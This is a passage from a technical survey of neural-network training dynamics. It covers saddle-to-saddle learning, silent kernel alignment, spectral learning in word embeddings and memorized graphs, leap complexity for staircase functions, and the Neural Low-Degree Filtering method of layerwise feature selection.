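| 3 | 2.87 | 0.0004 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 7 | 3.00 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| 9 | 3.00 | 0.98 | below 0.001 |

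The error stays near 10, drops to about 1, stays there, and drops again. If the kernel had kept its starting value, both modes would have had the eigenvalue 0.000002. The unlearned part of each would have shrunk at the same relative rate, taking about 350,000 units of time to halve.

The plateaus depend on $m_0$ being small. The strong mode takes 0.73 units of time to rise from 10% to 90% of its final value, and the weak mode takes 2.2, almost regardless of $m_0$. But the wait before each rise grows in proportion to $\ln(1/m_0)$ as $m_0$ shrinks. With $m_0=0.1$ there is no plateau between the drops, because the network has already learned about 40% of the weak mode by the time it has learned 90% of the strong one.

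Random weights mix the modes in the hidden layer, so giving each mode its own route requires a special choice of weights. The gradient equations contain terms that gradually separate the modes by pushing them towards perpendicular directions in that layer. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks from small random weights on 32 input patterns with 1,000 output features, which they generated from a five-level tree. The S-shaped curves described the results reasonably well, apart from a delay that the researchers attribute to competition between modes. A network with tanh units also followed the curves, although they warn that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

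### From one saddle to the next

During a plateau the gradient is almost zero because the network is near a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Setting all the weights to zero gives one such point, because nothing moves at $a=b=0$ but any small positive $a$ and $b$ grow. The network is at another when it has learned the strong mode and the weak mode is still at zero. For two-layer linear networks, every stationary point that is not a global minimum is a saddle, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

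In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, training passes close to a series of saddle points. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), the network becomes more complex with each move from one saddle to the next, while the loss alternates between long plateaus and sharp drops. In a linear network, the complexity is the number of modes learned so far. If the hidden layer has too few units for all the modes, the network learns only the strongest ones that fit.

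Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, proved a precise version for whitened inputs. They initialized the output layer at zero and the first layer with random perpendicular directions, with squared weights proportional to a small number $\rho$. In the limit of small $\rho$, a network with enough hidden units has learned every mode stronger than $1/(2\tau)$ and none of the weaker ones at time $t=\tau\ln(1/\rho)$. Modes of strength 3 and 1 therefore appear at $\tau=1/6$ and $\tau=1/2$. The time spent at each saddle grows as $\ln(1/\rho)$, but the time taken to move to the next one does not depend on $\rho$.

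Martin and colleagues also let the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs grow together. The strengths then fill a continuous range, and the threshold $1/(2\tau)$ moves smoothly down through them. The steps merge, leaving no visible plateaus in the loss curve between modes. A network can therefore learn modes in order of strength even when its loss curve is smooth. The results describe the fit to the training data, not test error. The limit of small $\rho$ is also far from ordinary practice: in one simulation with 500 inputs, they used $\rho=10^{-40}$ to show the moving threshold clearly.

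Networks with nonlinear units behave similarly, but the proofs are less complete. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) analyses how a deep network with very small initial weights leaves the saddle at the origin. The weights stay near the saddle until they move along an escape direction, and then the loss drops suddenly. Experiments have shown several plateaus in such networks, but *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* notes that, as of 2025, no proof covered the whole of training in deeper networks.

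### Silent alignment

The loss hardly moves on the first plateau, but the kernel changes shape. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, called this silent alignment. They studied a linear network with one output, $f(x)=b^\top W_1x$, and the target $s\,\beta\cdot x$, where $\beta$ is a direction of length 1. The NTK of this network is

$$K(x,x')=x^\top W_1^\top W_1x'+|b|^2\,x\cdot x'.$$

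With small random weights and a wide hidden layer, it has almost no preferred direction at the start. If the inputs are whitened, the part of $W_1$ along $\beta$ then grows exponentially while the rest stays near its initial size. After a time of order $1/s$, the kernel is close to

$$|b|^2\,\big[x\cdot x'+(\beta\cdot x)(\beta\cdot x')\big],$$

so the target function has twice the eigenvalue of any linear function uncorrelated with it. In a linear network with $L$ layers of weights, it ends with $L$ times the eigenvalue. For two layers, the loss starts to fall only after a time of order $\ln(s/\sigma^2)/s$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the initial weights. Reducing $\sigma$ delays the fall in loss without delaying the alignment.

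#### When the result is still kernel regression

After alignment, only the overall size of the kernel changes. Write it as $g(t)K_\infty$, where $K_\infty$ is the final kernel and $g$ grows from nearly zero to 1. On the training set, with $\mathbf K_\infty$ for the corresponding matrix,

$$\frac{d\mathbf r}{dt}=-\frac{g(t)}{n}\,\mathbf K_\infty\mathbf r.$$

If we rescale time so that it runs at speed $g(t)$, this becomes the fixed-kernel law for $K_\infty$. The kernel's growth therefore changes the speed of training but not the path it follows. Because the output was close to zero when alignment ended, the trained network computes almost the same function as kernel regression with its final NTK and no penalty.

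This requires the kernel's eigenfunctions to stop rotating before the loss falls appreciably. If they are still rotating as the loss falls, the network's output is a sum of contributions from several different kernels. With several outputs, even the weakest mode has to align before the strongest begins to grow.

The learning-curve equations do not automatically apply to such a network. They assume a kernel chosen independently of the training sample, but $K_\infty$ depends on the training labels.

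Atanasov and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 whitened MNIST images of 0s and 1s. The kernel's alignment with the labels settled at around time 50, before the loss began to fall at around time 300. Regression with the final NTK closely matched the network's outputs on test images, while regression with the initial NTK did not. They found a similar pattern in a residual network trained with Adam on 100 whitened CIFAR-10 images. These nonlinear cases are more convincing evidence than the linear network, where regression with the kernel from any moment of training gives the same final function.

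#### Inputs that are not whitened

When the inputs aren't whitened, the early gradient moves the weights towards $\Sigma\beta$, where $\Sigma$ is the data covariance and $\beta$ is the vector of target weights. The inputs correlate with the labels along this direction, which can differ a lot from $\beta$. For example, if two inputs have variances 1 and 0.1 and the target depends equally on both, $\Sigma\beta$ is about 39 degrees away from $\beta$. The weights must turn through that angle as the output grows, so the kernel changes shape while the loss is falling.

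Atanasov and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 images with different amounts of whitening. The less they whitened the images, the further a trained ReLU network departed from regression with its final NTK, although that kernel still predicted the network's outputs much better than the initial one. Martin and colleagues expect the early alignment in their model to persist without whitening. This is compatible with Atanasov and colleagues' result because the early alignment is with the correlation matrix, which need not point towards the final solution.

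The guarantee that alignment comes before fitting is also weaker for deeper networks. With $L \geq 3$ layers of weights, the alignment time and the fitting time both grow as $\sigma^{-(L-2)}$ when the initialization scale $\sigma$ shrinks, so a smaller initialization no longer makes alignment much faster than fitting. In simulations, alignment still came first.

#### Alignment after a single step

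Even one gradient step can turn a kernel towards the labels. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculated the effect on the feature kernel of each layer, which is the inner product of that layer's values at two inputs. In the infinite-width limit of a feature-learning network, every layer starts with the same kernel matrix $\mathbf K_x$, the matrix of inner products of the inputs divided by their dimension. A step of size $\eta$ changes the kernel of layer $\ell$ to

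$$\mathbf K_x+\frac{\eta^2d_\ell}{n^2}\,\mathbf K_x\mathbf y\mathbf y^\top\mathbf K_x,\qquad d_\ell=\frac{\ell(\ell+1)(2\ell+1)}{6}.$$

The new term strengthens a single direction, $\mathbf K_x\mathbf y$, which the labels determine. The term's factor $d_\ell$ is 1, 5, 14 and 30 for the first four layers, so deeper layers change more.

Bhandarkar and Hanin found that kernel ridge regression with the new kernel gives the old kernel's prediction multiplied by a constant of at least 1. This partly undoes the shrinkage caused by the ridge penalty, but also amplifies noise. Without a penalty, the constant is exactly 1, so both kernels give the same prediction.

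For noisy linear targets with fewer examples than input dimensions, the training step can improve predictions on new data if the inputs vary strongly along one direction and the target depends on that direction enough to stand out from the noise. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the new kernel never outperforms the old one with a well-chosen penalty. A kernel can therefore align better with the labels without predicting new data any better, although this result covers only one step in a linear network.

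### Measurements in nonlinear networks

By 2020 several groups were measuring how the empirical NTK changes in ordinary networks. In *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, Baratin, George and colleagues (2020) first trained a six-layer network on a task simple enough to plot, deciding whether a point in a square lies inside a central disk. After some training, the leading eigenfunctions of the NTK showed the circular boundary between the classes. The 20th eigenvalue was 1.5% of the largest at the start of training and 0.2% after 2,000 steps.

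In VGG19, a deep convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the kernel's average and largest eigenvalues had grown more than a hundredfold by the time the network classified every training image correctly. The large eigenvalues grew faster than the small ones, so the effective rank fell to less than a tenth of its starting value early in training. The effective rank equals the number of eigenvalues when all are equal and approaches 1 when one dominates. On batches of 100 images with ten outputs each, the top 40 of the 1,000 eigenvalues came to account for more than 70% of their sum.

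The eigenvectors changed too. Baratin and colleagues measured the kernel's similarity to the labels with centred kernel alignment, a score between 0 and 1 that is high when the labels lie along a few dominant eigenvectors. The score kept rising during training. The network's accuracy improved at the same time, so the alignment was not silent. A larger learning rate made the effect stronger, and the effective rank settled about a third as high with a rate of 0.01 as with 0.003.

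When they randomized many of the training labels, the kernel became more aligned with the clean labels of test images than with the noisy labels of training images while test accuracy was improving. A rising score therefore need not mean that the kernel is memorizing the training labels. The effective rank began to rise again when the network started to overfit.

Another experiment mixed 10,000 ordinary MNIST digits with 1,000 harder examples, either digits with random labels or handwritten Japanese characters. Alignment rose faster and higher on the ordinary digits. Alignment on the Japanese characters, which have a learnable pattern unlike the random labels, also increased later in training.

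According to Atanasov and colleagues, a 2020 study by Fort and colleagues found that the kernel could change rapidly early in training, and that a kernel method using the learned kernel then approximated the network well. Paccolat and colleagues studied labels that depend on only some of the input directions. They found that the first layer of a two-layer network with tiny initial weights became nearly insensitive to the other directions. Inputs that differ only in those directions then have nearly the same hidden values, so the kernel treats them alike.

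These measurements match the direction of change that the linear theory predicts. They do not establish that the change causes good generalization, and the shuffled-label results of Göring and colleagues are a reason for caution. Nonlinear layers also affect which features later layers can use, and a network in which each mode follows a single S-shaped curve cannot represent this effect.

### Word vectors learned one direction at a time

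Word embeddings provide a language example that is close to the solvable case. The word2vec algorithm represents each word by a vector and adjusts the vectors so that their inner products reflect which words appear near each other in text. A simplified version has a symmetric matrix $M$ of normalized co-occurrence statistics and a matrix $W$ whose rows are the word vectors, and trains $WW^\top$ to match $M$. Under squared loss with a suitable scale for time, gradient flow gives

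$$\frac{dW}{dt}=(M-WW^\top)\,W.$$

If the initial vectors do not mix the eigenvectors of $M$, the component $m$ of $WW^\top$ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\mu$ follows $dm/dt=2m(\mu-m)$. This is the equation for one mode of the linear network, with $\mu$ in place of the strength $s$. From a small start, the model learns the largest positive eigenvalues first. It never learns the negative ones, because $WW^\top$ cannot have negative eigenvalues.

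In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) replaced the word2vec loss, which is not a squared loss, with its fourth-order Taylor approximation around zero. In experiments, the resulting model's training and final performance on test tasks were very similar to those of word2vec. Their solution for the training dynamics depends only on corpus statistics and training settings. In this solution, the model learns perpendicular directions one at a time, and each new direction raises the effective rank of the embedding.

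*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) explains that word vectors of length $d$ hold only the top $d$ eigenvectors, so longer vectors add progressively finer distinctions. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) models each word as a set of two-valued attributes, such as singular or plural, where attribute $k$ has a strength $s_k$ between 0 and 1. In this model, some leading eigenvectors correspond to single attributes and others to products of attributes. The eigenvalue for a pair is proportional to $s_ks_{k'}$, so combinations tend to have smaller eigenvalues, much as higher-degree parity functions do for binary inputs.

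The loss function can remove this order. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the solution of Saxe and colleagues to a simplified model that predicts the next word. The model learns the singular directions of the data at different times under the plain squared loss, but all together under a suitably weighted one.

### Memorized graphs

Eigenvectors of the data also appear in models that only have to memorize isolated facts. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained transformers and Mamba models on the links of a graph. Each example had one node as input and a neighbouring node as output. The trained models gave similar vectors to nodes that were close in the graph, including nodes that never appeared together in an example. The simplest way to store the links would have been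 a lookup table, with unrelated vectors for the nodes and a weight matrix that records which pairs are linked.

The four points on a circle show how this can happen if we treat them as a graph in which each point links to its two neighbours. The matrix of links has the same eigenvectors as the earlier kernel: the constant pattern with eigenvalue 2, the two two-and-two patterns with eigenvalue 0, and the alternating pattern with eigenvalue $-2$. If we use the two-and-two patterns as coordinates, the points $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ form a square in the correct order, with opposite points farthest apart, even though the data contain only neighbouring pairs. The leading eigenvectors combine information from many links, so they reflect distances of several steps.

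This arrangement made a hard task learnable. The task used graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, in which many separate paths lead out from one centre. Given the end of a path, the model had to name the first node after the centre. A model that stored the links as a lookup table would have to chain up to ten lookups, with no feedback on the steps between. After training on the links and on the answers for 75% of the paths, models reached up to 100% accuracy on the rest. The vectors of the first and last nodes in each path had become similar, which also happened when the models trained only on the links.

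Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested several explanations for why the models learn this geometry rather than a lookup table, and found that none was adequate. The models had enough capacity for a table, which for sparse graphs such as these needs at most about twice the storage of the geometry. The table is also easier to learn. On small graphs, wide models stored the links in a table within two training steps but took about 100 to form the geometry. The researchers suggest that this is a minimal case of grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data.

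Noroozizadeh and colleagues found a partial answer in a simpler two-layer model that uses the same vectors for inputs and outputs. After training with cross-entropy loss, these vectors lay almost entirely along a few leading eigenvectors, even though they had 100 coordinates, more than the number of nodes. Mode-by-mode learning under squared loss does not explain this, because a linear network with enough hidden units eventually learns every mode and looks low-rank only if training stops early. In the cross-entropy model, the weaker directions faded during training and did not return. The researchers have a partial proof of why this happens, but not a full account of what the model converges to.

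For transformers, the link to eigenvectors is still a conjecture. Their vectors resemble those of the two-layer model but are less orderly, and the proposed explanation is that transformers mix geometry with lookup. Models with separate input and output vectors can also learn the alternating pattern, which places neighbouring nodes far apart. A theory of how geometry and lookup mix would have to describe the training of deeper networks, where the spectral components affect one another.

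## How successive layers select features

With a fixed kernel, learning a component of degree $D$ in $d$ inputs takes about $d^D$ examples, whatever else the target contains. If training changes the kernel, learning one component can make another easier to learn, so some high-degree components need few examples while others still need many.

### Two targets of the same degree

Suppose the inputs are $d$ independent values of $\pm1$, and compare the targets

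$$x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3\qquad\text{and}\qquad x_1x_2x_3.$$

Both targets have degree 3 and depend on three inputs, which training has to identify. A fixed kernel that treats all inputs alike needs about $d^3$ examples to learn the last term of either target.

A network can learn the first target, a staircase function, far more efficiently. *The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) named these functions, in which chains of lower-degree components lead up to the high-degree ones. It proved that a gradient-based method that trains one layer at a time learns them in polynomial time.

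To see why the extra terms help, take a hidden unit with output $\sigma(w\cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is the activation function and the initial weights have size $1/\sqrt d$. While the network's output is close to zero, gradient descent changes the weight $w_i$ at a rate proportional to $\mathbb E[f^*(x)\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,x_i]$. When the weights are small, multiplying $\sigma'(w\cdot x)$ by a product of inputs and averaging the result gives roughly a constant times the product of the weights on those inputs.

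- **Product alone.** The weight $w_1$ changes at a rate proportional to $w_2w_3$, which is only about $1/d$. The weights $w_2$ and $w_3$ are equally slow, and all three have to grow together.
- **Staircase.** The term $x_1$ changes $w_1$ at a rate that does not depend on the other weights, so $w_1$ grows at once. The term $x_1x_2$ then changes $w_2$ at a rate proportional to $w_1$, which is no longer small. Once $w_2$ has grown too, $x_1x_2x_3$ changes $w_3$ at a rate proportional to $w_1w_2$.

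These rough estimates of the number of steps assume that training uses one new example per step, with step size $\eta$. For the product alone, the weights start at $1/\sqrt d$ and grow at the rate $1/d$, so they need $\eta t\approx\sqrt d$ to double. Noise from individual examples moves each weight by about $\eta\sqrt t$, which must stay below $1/\sqrt d$. Dividing the first condition by the second gives $\sqrt t\approx d$, or $t\approx d^2$ steps. For the staircase, $\eta t\approx1$ is enough. The noise in all $d$ weights together has length $\eta\sqrt{td}$, which must stay below 1, so $t\approx d$. With 100 inputs, and ignoring constants, the product takes 10,000 steps and the staircase takes 100.

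### Leap complexity

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended the idea to targets whose terms add several inputs at a time. A target's leap is the largest number of new inputs that any term adds when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. For example, $x_1+x_1x_2x_3+x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6x_7$ has leap 4, because its last term adds four new inputs.

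One conjecture is that a fully connected network needs about $d^{\max(\text{leap}-1,\,1)}$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, if the target depends on a fixed number of inputs and each step uses a new example. There may be exceptions for special values of the target's coefficients.

| Target | Degree | Leap | Examples for a fixed kernel | Steps for a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ | 3 | 1 | $d^3$ | $d$ |
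| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 3 | 3 | $d^3$ | $d^2$ |
| $x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 4 | 2 | $d^4$ | $d$ |
| $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 4 | 4 | $d^4$ | $d^3$ |

Adding the term $x_1x_2$ to the target $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ therefore makes it cheaper to learn by a factor of about $d^2$.

For Gaussian inputs, Hermite polynomials replace the products, and each new input counts toward the leap as many times as its degree. The cubic $h_3(z_1)$ has leap 3, but $z_1+h_3(z_1)$ has leap 1 because the linear term already identifies the input. Abbe and colleagues trained a five-layer residual network on 500 Gaussian inputs, and it got stuck on a plateau with the cubic alone but not with the sum.

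A more demanding experiment used a two-layer network with 300 hidden units and $d = 100$ binary inputs. The target was the sum of $x_1$ and the products of the first 5, the first 9 and the first 14 inputs. The network learned the four terms in order, with plateaus between them, after roughly $d$, $d^3$, $d^3$ and $d^4$ (about a hundred million) steps, as predicted from their leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. There are about $4\times10^{16}$ products of 14 inputs out of 100, so by the conservation law for learnability, a kernel that treats all inputs alike would need at least $2\times10^{16}$ examples to recover half of the last term.

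#### What the theorems cover

The main theorem covers a more restricted case than the conjecture:

- The inputs are independent Gaussian variables, and every step uses a new example.
- The network has two layers and a smooth activation whose Hermite coefficients are nonzero up to the target's degree.
- The first layer trains before the output weights, which start extremely small. An added projection step stops the first-layer weights from growing too large.
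- The target is a sum of nested products of Hermite polynomials, and each new term adds at least 2 to the degree.

Under these conditions, the first-layer hidden units whose initial weights have suitable signs find the relevant inputs in about $d^{D-1}$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, where $D$ is the leap. The proof that the output weights can then fit the target covers fewer cases, including $x_1x_2x_3$. The staircase has leaps of 1, so the theorem excludes it. The order-$d$ figure for the staircase comes from a 2022 paper by the same three researchers.

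The evidence that networks cannot be faster is weaker. Abbe and colleagues studied algorithms that receive only noisy averages of the label multiplied by functions of the input. They proved that on binary inputs, these algorithms need at least about $d^{\text{leap}}$ queries. This matches the conjectured amount of computation for a leap of 2 or more, since each training step handles $d$ weights. However, the bound does not cover training on single examples. Reusing examples may also reduce the number needed, and Abbe and colleagues conjecture that $d^{\max(\text{leap}/2,\,1)}$ would then be enough.

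Finding the relevant inputs does not guarantee a good fit. With 50 Gaussian inputs and the target $z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3$, a two-layer network quickly aligned its weights with the three relevant inputs but then had difficulty fitting the terms. A five-layer residual network reached a better fit faster. Two layers are enough to represent this function, so the benefit of depth must come from training, and the target's leap does not explain it.

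### Neural Low-Degree Filtering

The leap describes targets built from a few independent coordinates, which photographs do not have. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, propose a procedure that can be run on any labelled dataset and gives an explicit rule for the features that each layer selects. Let $z(x)$ be the list of current features, which at the start are the inputs themselves, and shift the labels $y$ so that their average is zero. Neural Low-Degree Filtering, or Neural LoFi, then repeats four steps for each layer:

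1. Average the features weighted by the label, $u=\mathbb E[y\,z]$.
2. Form the label-weighted moment matrix $C=\mathbb E[y\,zz^\top]$.
3. Keep the direction of $u$ and the $k$ eigenvectors of $C$ with the largest absolute eigenvalues. Project the features onto these directions to get a short list $g(x)$.
4. Lift the short list through a random nonlinear map. The new features are $\sigma(Rg)/\sqrt p$, where $R$ is a fixed random matrix with $p$ rows.

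After the last layer, the method fits a linear output to the final features. It computes the averages over the training set and needs no backpropagation.

The target $x_1x_2$ on binary inputs illustrates the role of the matrix $C$. For this target, $u$ is zero, and the only nonzero entries of $C$ are $C_{12}=C_{21}=1$. Its leading eigenvectors are $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ in the first two inputs, with eigenvalues 1 and $-1$. The projected features are $(x_1\pm x_2)/\sqrt2$, and their squares are $1\pm x_1x_2$. A curved activation makes these squares available to the next layer, and the quadratic target is a linear function of them. Principal component analysis, which ignores the labels, would find no preferred direction, because these inputs all have the same variance.

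### Where the matrix comes from

The matrix $C$ arises when a network trains from very small weights. Gradient flow changes the weights $w$ of one hidden unit at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\mathbb E\big[(y-f)\,a\,\sigma'(w\cdot z)\,z\big],$$

where $a$ is the combined effect of the later layers on this unit's contribution to the output. If all weights are small, then $f$ is close to zero, $a$ is nearly the same for every example, and $\sigma'(w\cdot z)\approx\sigma'(0)+\sigma''(0)\,w\cdot z$. Substituting these gives

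$$\frac{dw}{dt}\approx a\,\big[\sigma'(0)\,u+\sigma''(0)\,Cw\big].$$

The first term pushes every unit along the line spanned by $u$. The second term multiplies the component of $w$ along an eigenvector of $C$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $e^{a\sigma''(0)\lambda t}$. Since $a$ is positive for some units and negative for others, both large positive and large negative eigenvalues lead to growth in some units, so Neural LoFi ranks eigenvalues by absolute value. Each unit starts with a random mixture of the eigenvectors, which the random matrix $R$ reproduces.

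Dandi and colleagues proved the approximation for training one layer at a time, when each layer's initial weights are vanishingly small compared with those of the layer before. The proof also requires a smooth activation. The second term disappears if $\sigma''(0)=0$, as it does for tanh without a bias.

The proof also covers only a short period, of order $\alpha$ if the current layer's weights have size $\alpha$. In that time, the second term changes the weights by at most order $\alpha^2$, a tiny fraction of their size, whereas the algorithm assumes that the leading eigenvectors have come to dominate. The step from the theorem to the algorithm is therefore a hypothesis, as the researchers acknowledge.

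A second argument holds without such extreme differences in scale. The neglected terms involve products of several features. If the current features have $m$ effective degrees of freedom, there are about $m^k$ independent products of degree $k$, so a random initial direction typically has a squared overlap of only about $m^{-k}$ with the one product that matters. Averaging over the data then suppresses the higher terms. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the measured overlaps fell as the degree increased, for the raw images and for the features of three successive layers.

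### Correlation against complexity

An eigenvector of $C$ corresponds to a function of the input, $\psi(x)=v\cdot z(x)$. Dandi and colleagues showed that the leading one maximises

$$\big|\mathbb E[y\,\psi(x)^2]\big|$$

among functions of norm 1, where the norm comes from the current kernel $K(x,x')=z(x)\cdot z(x')$. Each further eigenvector solves the same problem among functions orthogonal to those already chosen. If $\phi_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenfunctions and eigenvalues of that kernel, the function $\sum_i b_i\phi_i$ has squared norm $\sum_i b_i^2/\lambda_i$, so components with small eigenvalues are expensive.

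A feature $\psi$ built from a single eigenfunction has norm 1 when $\psi=\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,\phi_i$, and it then scores $\lambda_i\,|\mathbb E[y\phi_i^2]|$. An eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1 and a correlation of 0.1 scores 0.1, while one with eigenvalue 0.01 and a correlation of 1 scores 0.01, although its square predicts the label much better. Each layer therefore favors features that are both related to the label and simple under the current kernel.

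The lift then uses the selected features to produce a new kernel under which other functions are simple. In this picture, a deep network applies a series of kernels, each depending on the labels through the previous kernel. As the layers grow wider, the selected features converge to fixed functions if their eigenvalues are separated from the rest.

### How many examples a feature needs

With a finite sample, random fluctuations also produce large eigenvalues in $C$. A feature emerges when its true score $\rho$ rises above this noise. Let $\lambda_j$ now be the kernel eigenvalues that remain after removing the features already found, and define

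$$D(r)=\sum_j\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+r}.$$

This is the total learnability from kernel regression, with $r$ as the threshold, so it roughly counts the remaining eigenvalues above $r$. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the noise is at most $r\sqrt{D(r)/n}$, where $r$ takes the value that makes this largest, up to the top remaining eigenvalue. The feature therefore emerges by about

$$n\approx\frac{r^2D(r)}{\rho^2}$$

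examples. If 100 remaining eigenfunctions share the eigenvalue $\lambda$, the noise is largest at $r=\lambda$, where $D(r)=50$. A feature whose squared value has correlation $c$ with the label has $\rho=\lambda c$, so it needs about $50/c^2$ examples. That is 200 for a correlation of 0.5 and 800 for 0.25.

The proof assumes that the labels and the kernel are bounded, that combinations of the eigenfunctions rarely take extreme values, and that the earlier features have already emerged. It gives an upper limit on the noise, so a feature could emerge sooner.

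Dandi and colleagues tested the criterion on a synthetic task with a hidden hierarchy. They formed $\sqrt d$ hidden variables from $d$ Gaussian inputs, each variable a random quadratic function of the inputs. The label was the tanh of a random quadratic function of these variables. A fixed kernel needs at least about $d^4$ examples to do better than guessing. Neural LoFi, starting here from a random lift of the inputs, should recover the hidden variables from about $d^{2.5}$ examples, which leaves the second layer a quadratic problem in only $\sqrt d$ variables. With 100 inputs, these scalings give about 100 million examples for the fixed kernel and 100,000 for Neural LoFi.

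In simulations with 80 to 140 inputs, the test error fell and the overlap with the hidden variables rose near the predicted sample size. The supporting theorem requires slightly fewer hidden variables than the experiments used. The example shows that, in this theory, depth helps when the target has a high degree in the inputs but each stage has a low degree in the previous stage's features.

### Tests on animals and vehicles

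Dandi and colleagues tested a fully connected version of Neural LoFi on separating animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 images, using lifts to 5,000 and 10,000 dimensions in their comparisons. Its test error was consistently lower than that of ridge regression on the pixels and that of three layers of random features. The best number of features to keep was not always the largest, and it rose or stayed the same as the training set grew. This fits the idea that weaker features emerge only from larger samples.

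Three further comparisons bear on whether the method describes networks trained by gradient descent.

| Comparison | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | Fully connected and convolutional networks, trained for different numbers of steps | Neural LoFi matched or beat gradient descent with few images or few steps |
| Learned features | Top 8 feature directions in each layer of a four-layer network, against 20, 40, 60 and 80 Neural LoFi directions; 10,000 test images, 8 random starts | Overlap grew layer by layer when the layers trained in turn |
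| Emergence | Eigenvectors from small samples, against those from 60,000 images; 100 random subsamples | Overlap rose sharply near the predicted sample sizes |

In the first comparison, gradient descent overtook Neural LoFi once it had enough data and steps. Ordinary training of all layers together overtook it sooner than training one layer at a time. Neural LoFi therefore accounts for what a network can extract early on, but not for its final accuracy.

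The second comparison is the most direct test of the theory. The researchers subtracted the overlap present before training, because a space of 80 directions overlaps partly with any 8 directions by chance. When they trained the layers one at a time, each layer moved towards its Neural LoFi features during its own turn and then stayed roughly where it was. When they trained all the layers together, over the first 200 steps, these clean transitions disappeared. The agreement is therefore clearest when the layers train one at a time, as the derivation assumes.

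The third comparison provides less evidence about networks than the others, although it looks the most impressive. Both sets of eigenvectors come from Neural LoFi, so the result shows that the criterion predicts when the method's own features become stable, but not that a network trained by gradient descent acquires them at those sample sizes.

For convolutional networks, the method averages $C$ over all positions in the image. Its first-layer filters included one that responded to colour and several that responded to edges, much like the filters that gradient descent usually produces. One feature responded to edges in general after one layer, but only to more specific patterns after several layers.

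### What a single pass loses

For the staircase target $y=x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$, a first layer that keeps only the leading directions discards $x_3$, and no later layer can recover it. The vector $u$ points along $x_1$, and the only nonzero entries of $C$ link $x_1$ with $x_2$, so $x_3$ has eigenvalue zero, like the irrelevant inputs. Yet this is one of the easiest degree-3 targets for ordinary training, which keeps changing the first-layer weights after the network has found $x_1$ and $x_2$. For $x_1x_2x_3$ alone, both $u$ and $C$ are zero, so the first layer has no directions to select.

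The second failure comes from stopping at second order. Dandi and colleagues studied Gaussian inputs and targets that depend on a few directions. They showed that one filtering step can find relevant directions from about $d$ examples if the target has a linear or quadratic part, but finds none if the target's lowest degree is 3 or more. Higher-order versions would replace the matrix with a tensor, whose leading directions can be much harder to compute.

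The first failure occurs because training never revisits a layer. In joint training, later layers change the error signal that reaches earlier ones, so the earlier layers can learn features they missed. The researchers list this backward correction and repeated passes over the data as future work.

Using the label in place of the residual also becomes less accurate as the output grows. In a simplified one-unit model, the first correction replaces $\sigma''(0)\,C$ with $\sigma''(0)\,C-\sigma'(0)^2\,\Sigma$, where $\Sigma=\mathbb E[zz^\top]$. This slows growth in directions where the features vary strongly. Partly whitening the features before forming $C$ is a practical way to account for this slowdown.

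### The average gradient outer product

Another matrix that researchers use to describe learned features is the average gradient outer product (AGOP),

$$G=\mathbb E\big[\nabla_xf(x)\,\nabla_xf(x)^\top\big].$$

The gradient here is with respect to the input, not the parameters as in the NTK. The leading eigenvectors of $G$ are the input directions to which the output is most sensitive. Simon and colleagues include the related "neural feature ansatz" among the simple empirical laws of deep learning. Under this ansatz, a trained layer with weight matrix $W$ has $W^\top W$ roughly proportional to a power of the AGOP taken with respect to that layer's inputs.

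For a predictor that has learned $x_1x_2x_3$, the AGOP $G$ is 1 on the diagonal for each of the three relevant inputs and 0 everywhere else, so it identifies all three even though $C$ is zero for this target. For the staircase, the three diagonal entries are 3, 2 and 1. But $G$ is computed from a function that a predictor has already learned, while $C$ is computed from only the labels and the current features.

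This difference matters for Recursive Feature Machines, which use the AGOP to learn features without a neural network. They fit a kernel predictor, compute its AGOP, use that matrix to change how the kernel compares inputs, and fit again. If the first fit learns nothing useful, its AGOP does little to improve the next one. Dandi and colleagues argue that on their hierarchical task, such a method would still need about $d^4$ examples, compared with $d^{2.5}$ for Neural LoFi. They infer this from a simpler quadratic model. The task also suits Neural LoFi, their own method, because every stage of it has the second-order signal that $C$ measures.

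## Low-order statistics first: in-context learning, diffusion models and language models

Neural LoFi computes the averages $\mathbb E[y\,z]$ and $\mathbb E[y\,zz^\top]$, which are first-order and second-order statistics of the labelled data. We can describe the learning order of a fixed kernel in the same terms. If an eigenfunction is a polynomial of degree $k$, its target coefficient depends on averages of the label times products of up to $k$ input coordinates. With two equally common classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, the coefficient of a linear eigenfunction depends on the difference between the class means. The coefficient of a quadratic eigenfunction also depends on the difference between the class covariances. A kernel that learns low degrees first therefore uses the class means first, then the covariances, then higher-order dependence.

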